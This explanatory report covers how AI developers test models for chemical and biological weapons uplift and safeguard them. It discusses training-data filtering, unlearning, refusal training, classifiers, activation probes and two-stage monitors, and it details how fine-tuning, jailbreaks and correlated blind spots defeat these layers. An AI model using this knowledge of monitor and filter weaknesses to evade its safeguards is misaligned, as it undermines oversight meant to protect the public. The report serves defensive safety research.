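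Anthropic estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. With the control group averaging 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, so the trial could not have shown a fivefold uplift. The groups were also small. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 percentage points on each average, and combining the ends of those ranges gives an uplift between 1.3 and 6.3 times. Every plan contained at least one critical failure.

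Anthropic ran another virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Participants using it made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their plans, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results. Even with the newer model, the plans still contained several errors that could make them fail.

In the laboratory trial, participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to learn procedures that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and received safety training but no technical instruction. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it completed all three core tasks.

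With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI making success slightly less likely or more than twice as likely.

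A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and its members grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. These differences matter in a threat scenario where attackers can keep trying for more than eight weeks.

### Why the trials disagree

Both novice trials gave people OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference between the models probably does not explain why the results differed. The tasks differed much more. The computer-based problems required only a correct answer, while in the laboratory people also had to handle cells, judge what they saw and get many steps right in a row. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

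Novices also failed to get the most from the models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often did better alone than with a novice using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. The models sometimes recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People will probably get better at using AI, so a 2025 trial may understate how much the same models could help them later.

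The two results are compatible if AI helps much more with knowledge than with practical work. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials that the laboratory trial supplied. None of this gives a developer much reassurance about a new model, because Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk, and much stronger models have appeared since their participants finished in August 2025.

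The control group also determines a trial's baseline. These three trials compared AI with internet resources, which is close to the fixed baseline in OpenAI's and Google's policies. The trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* found no gain over a comparable open model, which is a marginal comparison. An assessor cannot compare that result with Anthropic's 2.53 without accounting for the different baselines.

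### How much of the evidence concerns chemistry

None of these trials covered chemistry, and their results are a weak guide to it because chemical weapons require different skills and equipment. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Claude Opus 4 and relied partly on analysis by the UK and US governments' AI institutes. Its automated tests of Mythos 5.1 were all biological, and the chemical evidence it published for that model came from expert sessions, including the one in which an expert gave the model a 0.

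Other developers mostly use question sets. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used four, including WMDP's 408 chemistry questions and parts of ChemBench, which has more than 2,700 questions on chemistry in general. Amazon also had experts write questions about images of chemicals, but used them to check which requests the model answered or refused. Meta's 15 expert-marked chemical tasks for Muse Spark go further than any of these.

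### When testing cannot rule out the danger

Anthropic divides its tests into two types. A rule-out test is easy enough that a model that fails it is probably below the capability threshold. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it shows the model is above the threshold, and it usually requires a human trial. Most of Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 4 were rule-out tests, and passing many of these does not by itself show that a model is dangerous.

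Developers resolve this uncertainty with a precautionary rule. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" it. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, because missing safeguards could contribute to mass deaths, while unnecessary ones cost money and cause false refusals.

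Claude Opus 4 was the first major case. Its uplift of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had associated with acceptable risk, but Anthropic considered it too close to that figure to rule out the danger. The virology tasks and Deloitte's report added to the concern. In May 2025, Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but said it had not determined whether they were needed and might remove them if later tests were reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had an uplift of 1.70 and kept the lower level of protection.

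OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, treating it as High capability without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent did no better than earlier models on one virology test, but it correctly answered four of ten hard questions that mainly required searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought this skill at finding and combining sources would be particularly useful to an attacker.

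OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold, and that several small improvements could take a model over it even if none looked decisive. In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same kind of rule to cybersecurity, announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

The rule reduces the incentive to find out how dangerous a model is. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant safeguards are in place. That saves effort, but a model just over the threshold and one far above it then receive the same label.

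### The latest models

By 2026, Anthropic was treating its leading models as over the threshold for known weapons, and the harder decisions were about the higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. In June, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 the same way and judged its chemical and biological risk to be no higher than Mythos 5's.

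Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take a lot of expertise to catch, and no expert had rated the model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic still kept the extra limits on sensitive biology research that it had introduced for Mythos 5. It had applied a stricter rule to Opus 4, when doubt about known weapons was enough to treat the model as over the threshold. Doubt about new weapons led only to some additional safeguards.

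One exercise tested whether Mythos 5.1 could replace scarce experts. Two plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed.

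Every team used the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift directly. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it, but people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. In the laboratory trial, the control group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while the people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping.

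A similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 gave modestly better results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

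Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with that decision but objected that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would detect a dangerous model in advance. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, pointed out that Anthropic had apparently added no automated test for the higher threshold since May.

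## Safeguards built into the model

A developer can build safeguards into the model by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, trying to remove dangerous knowledge after training, or training the model to withhold it.

The choice between filtering training data and training the model to refuse affects which argument a developer can make for release. A model that never learned the material should do badly on capability tests even with its refusals removed, which supports an inability argument. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so the developer has to argue that users cannot get at it. Filtering happens before training, when there is no finished model to test, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability later would have to train the model again from the start to remove it by filtering.

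### Filtering the training data

Language models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Filtering removes dangerous documents from that collection before pretraining. The collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so developers need a check that uses very little compute per document.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for biology with two stages:

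1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further review, and they go straight into the training set.
2. A classifier, which the team trained on labelled examples, scores the remaining documents and drops those above a set level.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The strictest filter used only the blocklist and removed everything it caught, about 8% of the main training set. A looser filter added the classifier for the last phase of training, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

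The filtered models scored close to chance on a version of the WMDP biology test that doesn't show the model answer options to compare. The team saw no drop in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models (training them further on a smaller set of text) on biology text of the kind the filter had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either. That matters because many customers retrain models for harmless reasons and could otherwise undo a safeguard by accident.

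Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. A model with web search could find such text itself. The team expects little uplift from this, because a person could use the same search tool directly. SecureBio's concern about ChatGPT agent's search skills suggests that the uplift could be larger.

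### How well filtering holds

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is much more than earlier safeguards withstood, but the computing for one such run costs only about $50, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their figure assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They think the text may be harder to get than the computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. If they are right, filtering does more to stop novices than specialists, who would know what text to collect.

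Maiwald and colleagues left virus proteins out of the training data for models that work with protein sequences instead of language. The largest models lost the most ability on virus proteins and almost none on other proteins, but fine-tuning restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing. Developers usually publish the parameters of such models, so anyone can fine-tune them.

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi slowed the recovery of removed knowledge by filtering the training data and also interrupting training at intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone.

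Even the better of these figures is less than a hundredth of the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The gap comes partly from differences in measurement. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. The models also differed in size and training. A claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" therefore means little unless the developer states which text the testers used, how much they used, and what they counted as recovery.

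### Filters at the AI companies

Anthropic has published one experiment with a filter that removes pretraining data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the accuracy above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

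This is weak evidence about a frontier model, because even the unfiltered model knew little. The researchers also did not test fine-tuning, and they reported a single score for all the weapons questions, so the effect on chemistry is unknown. Most later work does not show that effect either. The 2026 experiments on language models used medicine, virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics, and none measured the removal of chemical knowledge.

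Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can do well in tests but fail in use. Their most accurate classifier, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on every document, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspected that the artificial documents they used to compare classifiers differed too much from real training data. A developer therefore has to test the trained model as well as the filter.

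OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model still scored 86.3% on the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark and 73.3% on the chemistry questions. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% and 76.5%. Without an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss-120b to compare, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the filter removed. It may have removed details that are more dangerous than those WMDP covers. But the scores show that a developer's statement that it filtered the data does not establish that a model lacks the knowledge.

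Outsiders rarely have more information than that. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists data filtering among Muse Spark's protections but gives no measure of its effect. The filters described in *Beam Model Technical Report* covered personal data and sexual content, and the model's developer put off filtering for other specific harms until future models.

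### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge that a model already has. The developer needs a "forget" set of text about the dangerous subject and a "retain" set of text about everything else. The oldest methods reversed ordinary training on the forget set, so the model became worse at predicting it. This often damaged the model's other abilities.

A method from 2024, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), became the usual point of comparison. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry what it has worked out about the text so far. RMU trains the model to reduce this quantity:

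loss = ‖h(forget) − r‖² + α ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the model's activations during unlearning, h₀ is the original model's activations, and r is a fixed random list of numbers. The first term is small when dangerous text produces meaningless activations, and the second is small when other text produces nearly the same activations as before. The developer sets α, the weight given to preserving the rest of the model.

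Suppressing knowledge in an existing model costs far less than training a new one, and the immediate results can look excellent. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine suppression methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. The methods lowered its WMDP biology score to between 20% and 34%, near the 25% expected from guessing. But at a typical fine-tuning setting, all nine versions returned to scores between 61% and 64% after an average of 23 to 70 steps.

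Unlearned knowledge can sometimes be recovered without fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers raised an unlearned model's biology score to 64.7%, slightly above its 64.4% before unlearning, without changing its parameters. Because the knowledge could be recovered this way, they concluded that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge rather than removing it.

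Researchers have since made recovery harder. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents an addition to existing methods. With it, attackers recover less of the lost knowledge after the same amount of fine-tuning, though they still recover some. Other defences work by slowing fine-tuning down. Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore the original speed, though this makes the model somewhat larger. Their proof covers a broad class of these defences, including one they had designed.

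Filtering is usually harder to undo than unlearning, but how much harder varies between experiments. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Undoing the filtering took 85 to 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million for the unlearning method RMU. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from a larger model, and filtering whole documents took only about 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU.

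Circuit breaking, a related method from 2024, scrambles the model's activations whenever it processes dangerous text. Unlike filtering, this also works on text that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to their filtered models, the models could no longer answer questions well from abstracts in the prompt. But fine-tuning on ordinary articles quickly undid circuit breaking when it was the only defence. No combination of defences stopped someone who both fine-tuned the model on biology text and supplied the documents.

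### What removing knowledge costs

Much of the chemistry that matters for weapons also has ordinary uses. A farmer needs to know which pesticides are dangerous to mix, a water engineer needs to know how chlorine reacts, and a doctor needs to know how to treat someone who has been poisoned. Answering their questions requires general facts about how substances react and harm the body. A model without those facts would be safer in one respect but less useful in medicine, farming and industry.

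In the experiments, this drawback appeared mainly in neighbouring subjects. When Chen and colleagues made their filter stricter, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of its target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. In their own experiment, they tried a strict biology filter that also dropped every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

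Unlearning causes similar damage, which a general test can miss. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 methods on four models, using biology and cybersecurity as the dangerous subjects. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. On one model, three methods changed very little, but RMU raised perplexity about 10,000-fold on the text the model was meant to forget and about 100-fold on harmless text from the same fields, without changing it on general text. A developer removing knowledge of chemical weapons should therefore test the model on toxicology, crop protection and drug chemistry, where general benchmarks have few questions.

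More precise filtering does less damage to a model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, so a document with a few dangerous sentences could stay in the training set without them. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, ended up about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to a 30-fold reduction in computing. The token-filtered model got slightly worse at biology, with no detectable loss in other subjects.

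Another approach is to train a model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject can be switched off. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own small module, trained mainly on text about that subject. A developer can switch a module off for the public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. It also held up about as well against fine-tuning on roughly half a million tokens, which is a small attack. The researchers expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. If the method works for chemistry, developers could withhold that subject from most users while keeping it available to those who need it.

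### Refusal training and safe completion

Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. The developer first trains the model to imitate good responses to a mix of harmful and harmless requests. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the first stage, OpenAI also has a model reason through the written safety policy before answering. It then removes the policy from the request and trains a new model on the reasoning and the answer, so that the new model learns to apply the policy from memory.

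Refusal training works best when the request reveals whether the user means harm, but a toxicology student and an attacker may ask the same question in the same words. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example in which OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request but refused a more suspiciously worded one for the same information. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals, which can be "shallow and brittle", to safe answers that still offer the user something.

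OpenAI's version of this, safe completion, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The grader scores each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and from 0 to 1 for safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores. As an invented example, suppose someone asks how a type of pesticide harms insects. A general explanation might get 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. A bare refusal would also get 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that added instructions for making something dangerous would get 0 for safety, so its reward would be 0 however helpful it was.

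The model learns to answer harmless questions fully, to give only general information on sensitive ones, and to decline requests it cannot safely meet and suggest an alternative. In June 2025, OpenAI applied the same idea to biology, saying its models would by default give the public high-level explanations and withhold detail a novice could misuse. The company considers step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting risky, so legitimate researchers lose some practical help, though it planned to give vetted institutions fuller access.

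To test safe completion, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with safe completion. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. On a wider set of prompts, it was safer when the user's intent was unclear and slightly less safe when the request was openly malicious.

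Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, with o3, which had refusal training. Graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to the biology prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Refusal rates don't capture this difference in residual risk, because they count a vague slip and detailed instructions as the same failure. The models also differed in other ways, so safe completion may explain only part of the improvement.

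Meta has also moved from training on one kind of request at a time to teaching Muse Spark the reasons behind its safety rules, so that the model could apply those reasons to situations the rules don't cover.

All these methods reward a model for what it writes, and a model can earn the reward without losing any knowledge. Developers rely on that knowledge remaining when they build helpful-only versions for capability tests, but an attacker who gets past the refusals may also be able to use the model's full ability. According to Maiwald and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo this kind of training at negligible cost.

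Developers can combine refusals with filtering, but this does not always work well. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered other questions. Their document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

### What each method protects against

When users can't retrain the model, the main concerns are jailbreaks and documents that users give it. Once the parameters are public, resistance to fine-tuning matters most. The ratings below are judgements based mostly on experiments in biology and medicine, and they may not hold for chemistry.

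| Method | Direct requests | Jailbreaks | Fine-tuning | Supplied documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Strong for knowledge the filter removed | Strong for the same knowledge, since the model has little to reveal | Moderate: better than the other methods, but cheap to undo with the right text | None: the model can use what it is given |
| Unlearning | Strong at first | Uncertain: much of the knowledge may still be there | Weak: often undone within tens of steps | Depends on the method: circuit breaking helps, at least until someone fine-tunes the model |
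| Refusal training and safe completion | Strong when the danger is clear from the request or the answer | Uncertain: the knowledge remains, so the result depends on how well the training holds | Weak: undone within a few hundred steps | Partial: the model can decline to use the text, but models with search tools often fail to |

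## Safeguards placed around the model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can put separate checks between the model and its users. If a user finds a wording that makes the model answer a dangerous question, another program can still block the answer, and staff can close the user's account. People who download an open-weight model can run it without any of these checks.

### One dangerous request, step by step

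Suppose a user asks an assistant for help purifying a restricted chemical. A large developer's system would handle the request in roughly this order:

1. The system checks the account. It may turn away users in countries the developer does not serve, and it looks up whether staff have approved this user for fewer restrictions.
2. A classifier reads the request. If the request scores above a set level, the system blocks it or sends it to a weaker model.
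3. The model reads the request and, if its refusal training works, declines.
4. If the model starts to answer, a classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.
5. The system logs the conversation, unless the customer has an agreement that the developer will store nothing.
6. Slower and more powerful classifiers search the logs later, and human reviewers examine what they flag. The reviewers can ban the user or, in extreme cases, tell the police.

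The last two steps happen after the model has answered, so they can only prevent further answers, which is useful if an attacker needs a lot of help. Anthropic and OpenAI assume that someone making a weapon would have to keep consulting the model for weeks or months, so a ban after the first few answers would cut off most of the help.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's classifiers for requests and answers are the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the "constitution" they start from, a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and allow. The rules on chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production, but allow school chemistry, lists of common medicines and the properties of household chemicals. Without the rules on what to allow, the classifiers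 would block far more harmless chemistry.

AI models then turn the rules into training examples. A helpful-only model writes requests that cover each rule, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals. The team translates and paraphrases the examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers train on the same content in many forms. A helpful-only model also generates new attacks, and the team adds harmless conversations collected from contractors. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples from them.

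The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to label a whole request as harmful or harmless. The output classifier estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Checking after every token lets users read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

Training the output classifier is harder, because each example has one label for the whole answer, while the classifier has to judge unfinished text. Stopping is also irreversible, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it on a mixture of the two:

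score = (1 − ω) × latest estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Using only the highest estimate from the start of training can make it unstable, because then only one token in each answer affects what the classifier learns. Suppose the estimates at three points in an answer are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would stop at the second point, so the later drop to 0.2 would make no difference.

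The team tested a version of the classifiers for chemical weapons on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using types of jailbreak that it had left out of the training data. The model with classifiers blocked 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. In 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. They increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

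The paid red team attacked an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any public product. The prototype's strong results are therefore only indirect evidence about the usable version.

### The cheaper version of 2026

The original classifiers checked the request and the answer separately, but some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer in the context of the whole conversation. This made the safeguards harder to get past but increased the computation they required by half.

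The team then reduced the computation needed by checking traffic in two stages. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the model's own activations for signs of harmful content. The model has to compute these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized model, the team calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe's scores are averaged over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

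If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier.

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguards (first design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
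|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design's clearest improvement is its lower cost. Assuming the first design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final one would add less than 1%. Its false refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuilt version of the older design. The improvement looks larger in their comparison because they use the 0.38% from the original paper. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so working scientists may notice the safeguards more than the average user does. Red-teamers found serious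 weaknesses in the final design less often than in the others.

### The first full public account of a protected release

Anthropic published the first full public account of the safeguards around such a model when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company tried to meet its ASL-3 standard, which required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean finding the most likely routes by which AI could help someone obtain and use a weapon and putting significant obstacles along them, rather than trying to block every conceivable route.

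The main concern was a universal jailbreak that anyone could find online and that left the model's abilities largely intact. Besides refusal training and real-time classifiers, the plan had these parts:

- Stronger classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks. They can be larger because no user is waiting for an answer.
- Staff vet customers who have a legitimate need for a model without the real-time classifiers.
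- A public bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks.
- Outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.
- Engineers adjust the classifiers when a new jailbreak appears, often within one to ten days. Deeper weaknesses may take weeks or months to fix.

In a trial of a rapid fix for jailbreaks, Anthropic had models write variations on jailbreaks from the first half of a set of red-team data, then retrained a classifier on those variations. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make, although deploying one could take days. But false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

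Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At that rate, an attacker working for 60 days would have such a jailbreak on 6 to 12 of them. An attacker who needed steady help would still be unable to get most of it, but Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against someone who could get what they need from a short conversation.

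The published version omits the evidence readers would need to check that assumption. It summarises the threat scenarios, but Anthropic keeps the details internal, so outsiders cannot tell which steps the company considered hardest or whether the classifiers cover them. The published version also leaves out how the safeguards work when another company hosts the model on its own systems, so customers who use Claude that way have no public evidence that the same protections apply. Other redactions cover commercial secrets, unfinished analyses and information that could help attackers.

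The report's tests of the released classifiers are also mostly about biology. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the items in the WMDP test and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test, both of which leave out some of the most dangerous questions. They blocked 100% of the items from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack. The report gives no comparable figure for chemistry, although it describes a large public red-teaming exercise that used chemical questions on an earlier system.

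### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI built a similar system for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, with a narrower first stage. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model compares the text with a written list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see that text. The system covers the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

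The list has three main categories. "Weaponisation" is help that has almost no legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders. "High risk dual use" covers practical help with modifying, growing or deploying an organism that can reproduce, including for vaccine research. A low-risk category covers general explanations, which the model may give to anyone.

OpenAI measured each stage's recall, the share of relevant content it catches. Recall was 96.0% for the topic classifier on examples resembling normal traffic, and 83.8% for the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples. A dangerous answer gets through if either stage misses it. If both rates applied to the same content and the stages' mistakes were unrelated, the pair would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%. The figure for everyday attacks is probably higher, since the monitor's test was designed to be hard. About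 a third of what the monitor flagged in that test was acceptable, because OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss less.

This is a cascade, in which the first stage exists to save money. Anthropic's probe has the same purpose. Either first stage can let through something dangerous that the second would have caught, so adding a cheap first stage never makes a system catch more unless that stage also contributes to the final decision, as Anthropic's probe does.

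### Safeguards on the 2026 models

In June 2026, Anthropic began sending risky requests to weaker models instead of refusing them. In Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, certain biology and chemistry requests go to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, available only to approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which followed in September.

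Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's first biology classifier so broad that it blocked almost every biology question. The alternative, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was to delay the release by weeks or months. By August, the company had added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier. In tests, biology requests went to Claude Opus 5, a weaker model, about 85% less often. People could get more help with lab results, symptoms and clinical work, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The announcement gave no figures for chemistry.

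Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive because the user still gets an answer, so the developer can set the classifier to flag more requests. But the system is only as safe as the weaker model and its own safeguards, so the developer has to assess both models before releasing the stronger one.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as High capability in biology and chemistry and adapts the safeguards to each. OpenAI added classifiers to Sol and Terra that read the model's activations and can pause an answer while another check decides whether to continue, according to a summary of the card by NeuralTrust, an AI security company. The two-stage monitor from 2025 remains in place for every conversation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* discusses the activation classifiers only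 as a defence against cyber abuse, so it is unclear how much they help with weapons-related requests. OpenAI kept the same safeguards when it updated Sol and Luna in August, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

### Why layers help only if they fail independently

Developers rely on several layers because each one misses something. How much a second layer adds depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests, and the system blocks a request if either filter flags it. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first filter misses 50. If the second also misses 5% of those 50, the pair misses 2.5 requests, or 0.25% of the total. If the second misses the same requests as the first, the pair still misses all 50, or 5%.

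Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. For two filters that each miss a share p,

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the share missed by both from 0.25% to about 1.7%, nearly seven times as much.

A developer gains more from adding a different kind of check than another of the same kind, because filters that learn from the same examples are likely to share blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on real jailbreak attempts and found that the scores of two separate classifiers were more closely correlated than those of the probe and a separate classifier. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

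Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed by replaying a sample of their red team's prompts:

| Layers in place | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
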